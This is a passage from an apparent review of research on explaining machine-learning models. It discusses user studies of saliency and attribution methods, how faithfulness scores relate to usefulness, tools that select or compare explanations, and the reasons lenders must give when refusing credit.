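| Guided backpropagation | 0.850 | 0.069 | 0.830 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 0.874 | 0.128 | 0.486 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM beat LIME on both tasks in the user study and on all three faithfulness measures, although the difference in deletion was tiny. The user study and the computed measures therefore agree for that pair. They conflict for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, where the faithfulness measures also conflict with each other.

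Other evidence suggests that guided backpropagation isn't very faithful. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ruined a trained image classifier by replacing its upper layers with random weights, but guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed. Guided backpropagation also did no better than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. These results make it hard to accept Kares and colleagues' tentative suggestion that guided backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most.

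The three methods' maps also looked different on screen. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clear copy of the photograph, LIME's over a faint copy, and guided backpropagation's map had no photograph behind it. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the Grad-CAM group. They showed the original photograph above every map to reduce the problem.

They also checked whether people made better estimates for the classes where a method scored better. For guided backpropagation and LIME, better deletion scores went with better estimates, but for LIME, better insertion scores went with worse estimates. Both patterns are uncertain because everyone in a group saw the same 12 classes, which gave each measure only 12 values per method. The analysis also allowed for differences between people but not between classes, so a class whose accuracy is easy to guess could have produced either pattern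 by chance.

### Editing reviews to change a model's answer

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) suspected that predicting a model's output was too hard a test, because someone may learn a few of the patterns it relies on without knowing how they combine. They asked 173 people to edit hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence in its classification of each review as "genuine" or "fake". The edits had to preserve what the review said about the stay.

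People guessed the model's verdict on each review, then edited the review for up to three minutes while watching the model's confidence change. They also saw highlighted words in the 20 training reviews, but not in the 10 test reviews mixed in among them. Each group had about 25 people. One model was BERT, which classified 89.8% of reviews correctly. People get only about 60% right on this task, so participants had little prior knowledge to rely on.

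Two groups saw local explanations of BERT from LIME or integrated gradients. Two others saw word weights from a much simpler linear model, which Arora and colleagues had trained on about 13,700 other reviews to imitate BERT's verdicts. The linear model agreed with BERT 88.2% of the time. One of the two groups shown its weights also saw the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict. The table gives the results of editing in the test, and how often people guessed BERT's verdict correctly across all 30 reviews.

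| Shown in training | Verdicts changed | Average fall in confidence | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12.4% | 9.2 points | 57.1% |
| LIME | 7.7% | 6.1 points | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.6% | 10.4 points | 56.6% |
| Weights from the imitation | 21.3% | 14.9 points | 60.5% |
| Those weights and the word list | 31.6% | 23.6 points | 55.7% |

The local explanations did not detectably help people in the test, but the word list clearly did. The imitation's weights alone also seemed to help, though the evidence was weaker after the analysis accounted for which reviews people had seen.

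Arora and colleagues didn't measure which explanation was more faithful to BERT, so their result doesn't show that a less faithful explanation taught people more. The imitation shows which words BERT tends to associate with fake reviews, and people need to know this to edit a review they haven't seen before. LIME's highlights apply only to the review being shown. The list also gave people words to add, and about 18% of their insertions in the test used a word from it.

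People did pay attention to LIME. The first word they replaced in a training review was among the fifth of words LIME ranked highest 67% of the time. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation.

The results for the other model, a logistic regression, show that a completely faithful explanation can still teach people very little. The model's prediction depends on a weighted sum over the words in the review, so its weights are as faithful as an explanation of it can be. People who saw the weights guessed its predictions correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't, and the difference was not significant. To use the weights to guess a prediction, a reader would have to remember them for many words and add them up. The same people lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points in the test,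 compared with 5.9 without explanations, which is at best a small benefit.

### Finding faulty models

Developers often want explanations to reveal defects in a model. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw predictions with attribution maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Some models were sound, and others had one of four faults.

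People firmly rejected models that gave wrong labels, and said they did so because of the labels rather than the maps. A model that relied on the background got median ratings of 2 with plain gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most people noticed that this model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended it. Everyone saw maps, so the results can't show how people would have done without them.

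In a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned some participants that a model might rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag in the corner of the image. Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 whether or not people had been warned. With SmoothGrad, it was 3 in both cases. The only lower median was 2, among people who had been warned and shown TCAV, a method that reports how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named.

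This may be partly because SmoothGrad's maps looked much the same whether or not the model relied on the tag. The researchers compared its maps of tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The average similarity was 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it ignored the tag, so even a careful user who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told the two models apart. TCAV raised fewer such false alarms, but it requires the user to suspect the right concept first.

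In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience. In one task, participants chose which of two ResNet18 classifiers was more likely to be right about an image. One classifier detected buses and trains, and the other had learned from mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's answer. Some people saw heat maps only while learning, and others also saw them while answering. One of the heat maps was an invented "oracle" that followed simple rules and, in the first task, always contained the right answer.

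| Heat maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, while learning | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, while learning | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, while learning | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for the number of tests, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. Even the oracle didn't clearly help, but each group had only about six people. Given the published intervals, a lead for the oracle in the first task would have had to be about 18 points to be significant. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because those intervals match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, even though each person gave many. Im and colleagues acknowledge that the study couldn't detect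 very small improvements, but it could easily have missed fairly large ones too.

### What a missing correlation shows

Colin and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence that a better faithfulness score doesn't mean a more useful method, but it is weaker than it seems, mainly because six methods are very few for estimating a correlation. With six methods, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.81 to 0.81, and a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance only about one time in six. Combining the three tasks adds data points but doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks differ in ways that affect utility regardless of the method.

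The gaps between methods can also be too small to matter. In Kares and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM and LIME had deletion areas of 0.127 and 0.128, a difference nobody would expect people to notice. Gaps in utility can be small compared with sampling error. On the leaf task, the utility scores of all six methods lay within 0.08 of one another. If people's accuracy within a group had a standard deviation of 12 points, slightly less than the lowest that Baer and colleagues found, the difference between two methods with 30 people per group would have a standard error of about 0.04. The largest gap would then be at most about two standard errors.

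Random error in either score pulls the observed correlation towards zero. If R<sub>F</sub> and R<sub>U</sub> are the reliabilities of the faithfulness and utility scores, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random error, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_F\,R_U}.$$

If the measures of faithfulness and user understanding both have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them shows up as 0.3. Systematic error can distort the correlation more. A deletion test that favours some methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness could even reverse the correlation's sign.

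Real methods also differ in more than faithfulness. Suppose each step up in faithfulness raises people's accuracy by 3 points but also comes with more cluttered maps, which lower it by 3. The correlation between faithfulness and accuracy would be zero even though faithfulness helps. This is a realistic worry, because Colin and colleagues found on one task that the simplest maps, measured by compressed file size, were the most useful. Differences in appearance could also create a correlation when faithfulness has no effect.

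The two scores may also measure different things. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on what a saliency map is for, which makes maps harder to evaluate and use. A deletion score measures how the model's output for one image changes when pixels are removed, while participants in the husky study had to find a rule that would hold for new images. Even perfect measurements of the two might be only loosely related.

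Developers often pick the method with the best deletion score and assume that it will help users most, but none of these studies supports that assumption. The choice of method may not matter much. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of user studies of saliency maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

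Researchers would need about 29 methods, each with its own group of participants, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. It would be cheaper to repeat Baer and colleagues' experiment with a real classifier, degrading one method's maps by known amounts.

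## Choosing or disclosing the more faithful method

A software designer who knows that one explanation method is more faithful than another can use that knowledge in three ways. The designer can show users only the more faithful method's output without mentioning the choice, tell them how well the method scored, or show them several explanations and let them decide which to believe.

### Software that picks the explanation

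TalkToModel answers typed questions about a model of tabular data, such as which features mattered most to a prediction. Slack, Krishna and colleagues built it partly because people struggle to choose among explanation methods (*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, 2022). Unless the user asks for a particular method, the system computes five explanations, four from LIME and one from KernelSHAP, and shows the one that does best on a removal test. The four LIME explanations differ in how quickly variants of the input lose weight as they get further from it.

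The test is a version of the prediction gap, which adds noise to the k top-ranked features and measures how far the output moves on average. TalkToModel uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and averages over 10,000 random draws. For a categorical feature, it swaps in a random value from the dataset 30% of the time. It adds up the results for every k from 1 to half the number of features and shows the explanation with the highest total. If two totals are within 0.01, it shows the explanation whose ranking changes less when the input changes slightly.

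In the spam filter example, the sender adds 0.2 to the score and either of two words adds 0.6. With only three features, TalkToModel tests just the top one. If half of all messages come from known senders, a ranking that puts the sender first scores 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03. A ranking that puts "free" first scores 0, because "winner" alone still adds the 0.6. LIME can produce either ranking, depending on its weighting. If one of its four settings put the sender first, TalkToModel would show that explanation. The user would learn which single feature could change the score, but not that the two words together matter more, or that another setting would have ranked them first.

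The system repeats the comparison for each input, so one patient's explanation may come from LIME and the next patient's from KernelSHAP, although the two methods' feature scores mean different things. The system may also fall back on its tie-break, stability, more often than its designers intended. As with the prediction gap, small noise may not change the output of a model that relies on thresholds, such as one made of decision trees. All five explanations then score close to zero on the faithfulness measure, and the system chooses the most stable one instead of the most faithful.

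Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals, using a tree-based model that predicts diabetes. Each person answered five questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a conventional dashboard.

| Group | Questions answered, dashboard | Questions answered, TalkToModel | Accuracy, dashboard | Accuracy, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
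| Health workers | 74.7% | 86.2% | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning professionals | 73.8% | 93.9% | 62.5% | 100.0% |

The accuracy figures cover only questions people answered. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

These differences are large, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the selection step, because the two interfaces differed in nearly every other way too. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, people had to open the right tab, find the right case and sort the features, whereas with TalkToModel they could ask directly. To test the selection step, researchers would have to give everyone the same interface, show some people the highest-scoring explanation and others a randomly chosen one, and compare how well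 the two groups predicted the model's output.

### Telling people how reliable an explanation is

LIME's scores vary from run to run because it tests a random sample of variants of the input. BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, gives each score a range that has a stated probability, such as 95%, of containing the feature's importance. In an example from the COMPAS data, the ranges overlapped after 100 variants, so it was unclear which feature ranked first, but after 2,000 variants one feature was clearly ahead. Halving the width of the ranges takes about four times as many variants.

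An explanation can have narrow ranges and still be unfaithful. Suppose we explain the spam message with LIME and give every variant equal weight. As the sample grows, the ranges shrink around scores of 0.3 for each word and 0.2 for the sender. But LIME's linear model is still wrong by 0.15 on all eight possible variants. For example, it predicts 1.05 for a message that the filter scores at 0.9. BayesLIME estimates this error separately, and the estimate doesn't vanish with more samples. Users would need to see that estimate to learn anything about faithfulness.

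Slack and colleagues used an uncertainty estimate to pick explanations, covered the parts of handwritten digits that the explanations ranked highest, and asked 31 people to name the digits. People were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7% with ordinary LIME. The higher error rate suggests that BayesLIME found more informative parts of the digit. Participants didn't see the uncertainty estimate, so the study didn't test whether seeing it helps. They also didn't have to learn anything about a model, so the result only concerns what people need to recognise a digit.

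In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) did show people the uncertainty in an explanation. Their participants played wine inspectors, who accepted or rejected wines with the help of a system that predicted quality from five chemical measurements, two of which were noisy. One version of the system showed ordinary attributions, a second added a margin of error to each attribution, and a third shifted credit away from the noisy measurements. Each person used two versions and judged 15 wines with each. The analysis covered 131 people.

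People who saw the margins of error took longer per wine than people who saw ordinary attributions (18.3 seconds against 15.3). They made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15, compared with 12.6, but neither this difference nor the difference in their trust in the system was significant. People made more correct decisions (about 13.9) and trusted the system more when the attributions shifted credit away from the noisy measurements. But this version also displayed a different overall score for the wine, with a smaller margin of error. The system was right about every wine in the study, so people may have done better simply because they had a clearer score to follow.

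In interviews with 12 other people, Wang and colleagues found a less obvious risk, that people can use the margin around an attribution to keep a theory the attribution contradicts. One woman expected a low level of vinegar taint to raise a wine's score, but the system gave it an attribution of −0.1 with a margin of 1.0. She used the margin to assume that the true effect was positive, and raised her estimate of the wine's quality by a full point. Someone who hears that a method is only moderately faithful could keep their own theory in the same way.

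The margins in that experiment came from noisy measurements, so they don't measure how faithful the method was. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested scores for the quality of the explanation itself. Participants judged whether an AI had answered a question about a photograph correctly, seeing the AI's written explanation but not the photograph. One score, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's claims about the photograph that a second AI confirms. The other, contrastiveness, measures how much better the explanation supports the chosen answer than the alternatives. Showing people the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, and they accepted wrong answers less often.

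People can therefore make good use of a quality score, at least when it helps them judge whether an answer is right. But visual fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the photograph, and even a perfect description could fail to give the AI's reasons.

No published experiment appears to have told people which of two methods is more faithful and then measured what they learned about a model. Han and colleagues came closest when they put invented faithfulness scores beside heat maps, describing each score as the share of nearby inputs for which the explanation and the model give similar outputs. But they scored individual heat maps and didn't compare methods. They also told participants that each image involved a different model, so nobody could build up an understanding of any one model, and they measured only whether people would recommend each model.

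A direct test of disclosure could use a model with a planted rule and two methods that clearly differ in how well they find it. All participants would see explanations from both methods, labelled A and B and shown in the same visual style. Researchers would tell one group that A is more faithful, tell a second group nothing about the methods, and falsely tell a third that B is more faithful. Everyone would then predict the model's outputs for new inputs, without seeing explanations for them. Including the third group would help show whether people act on such information at all.

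### Leaving people to reconcile several explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most considered two methods to disagree if they gave different top features, ordered the top features differently or gave opposite signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores weren't comparable between methods.

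Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 25 researchers, engineers and data scientists. Each saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions on the COMPAS data, and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradients times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were about an explanation matching their intuition, and 23% were about LIME and SHAP being suited to tabular data.

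Fourteen of the respondents had run into disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method with better documentation, and five had no way to settle them. Only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

Nobody knew which explanations in the survey were more faithful, so we can't tell how often people chose the more faithful one. Relying on intuition is risky because people tend to choose explanations that look plausible. One respondent noticed that gradients times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might mean the data was biased. If the network did rely on race, someone who rejected that explanation because it looked wrong would have missed the problem.

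Recent software makes disagreements easier to see. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) shows attributions from LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models) side by side, along with if-then rules taken from the same model. Each row is a feature, each column is a range of its values, and colour shows the average attribution. An earlier tool, Visagreement, compares only attributions for single predictions.

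XALIGN's users judge by eye how well the methods agree and resolve contradictions with their knowledge of the subject. The tool doesn't calculate agreement or which method is more faithful. Users' judgment may help an expert notice that a model has learned something absurd, but it can't show which explanation describes the model accurately. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so when they agree with each other against LIME, they are only partly independent evidence. Only three specialists evaluated the tool. They found it useful for identifying influential features, though the one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions.

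Disagreement can also be informative to someone who knows what each method measures. For the spam message, the Shapley value of "free" is 0.3, but removing "free" changes nothing. The two results suggest that something else in the message can have the same effect as "free". A user who sees only the "more faithful" explanation can't draw that conclusion. We don't know how many people would draw it after seeing both.

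### How much a better choice could gain

We can estimate what it is worth to choose well between two methods. Suppose people predict a model with accuracy a after learning from one method and b after learning from the other, where a is higher. Choosing at random gives an average accuracy of (a + b)/2. Using a measure that picks the better method with probability p gives pa + (1 − p)b. The difference is

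$$\text{Gain}=(p-0.5)(a-b).$$

Even a perfect measure gains only half the gap between the methods, because a random choice is right half the time.

To illustrate, we can treat the levels of correctness in Baer and colleagues' experiment with shifted heat maps as if they were competing methods. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Correctness of the two "methods" | Gap in people's accuracy | Gain if p = 0.75 | Gain if p = 1 |
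|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 70% | 14.6 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 85% and 70% | 8.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 70% and 55% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Choosing well matters most when one method is good and the other is clearly worse. If both are poor, people learn little from either. The gaps are also uncertain. For the top row, the 95% confidence interval for the gap implies a gain of 1.8 to 5.6 points when p is 0.75.

The calculation assumes that the measure picks the method people learn more from, but faithfulness measures are designed to pick the more faithful one. Suppose a measure identifies the more faithful method with probability q, and the more faithful method is also the more useful one with probability r. If these are independent, then

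$$p-0.5=2(q-0.5)(r-0.5).$$

If q and r are both 0.75, p is only 0.625, and the gain in the top row falls from 3.7 points to 1.8. If r is 0.5, the gain is zero no matter how good the measure is. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores didn't predict usefulness, which is consistent with r near 0.5 but could also reflect a poor measure or too few methods.

Gains this small would be hard to detect in an experiment. Given how much people's scores varied in Baer and colleagues' experiment, a study would need roughly 540 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.7 points. A perfect measure would raise the gain to 7.3 points, and the study would then need about 145 people per group.

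### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders have to choose reasons for a decision even without evidence about which method of choosing them helps people most. When they refuse someone credit, they must send an adverse action notice that states the "principal reasons". This requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the notice can't leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the regulation doesn't require a particular method of choosing reasons.

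The federal consumer finance regulator said in 2022 that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but as Shanklin and colleagues point out, the duties come from the Act and Regulation B, which still apply. A 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation but kept the notices.

Shanklin and colleagues also asked how far the law supports the Wells Fargo procedure described earlier, which lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. The procedure first groups related features into factors an applicant could understand, such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference profile the lender would approve, and divides that difference among the factors.

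The choice of reference profile affects which reasons rank highest. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their procedure with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature, but it also allows a profile right on the approval line. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line because a notice should explain why the applicant fell short and help them qualify next time. The regulation's official interpretation supports this choice by giving comparison with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark as an example of an acceptable method. Its other example is comparison with all applicants, so the regulation doesn't require a reference near the approval line.

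The law gives less guidance on factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 3 |
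| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payment and the recent applications. But if the applicant had missed the cutoff by 3.5, lower utilization alone would have been enough for approval, while fixing either named problem alone would not have been. And if the utilization figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

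Ranking the factors by the effect of improving each one alone would solve this problem but could leave out factors that matter. If a lender adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving just one changes nothing, so the notice would mention neither. Removing one word at a time misses both words in the spam filter for the same reason.

The rules don't specify how to divide a joint effect among the reasons in a notice, so a lender that uses Shapley values has to justify using them on other grounds. In this example, the lender could treat short history and high utilization as a single factor. Their joint contribution of 4 would then rank first, and the notice would list the combination.
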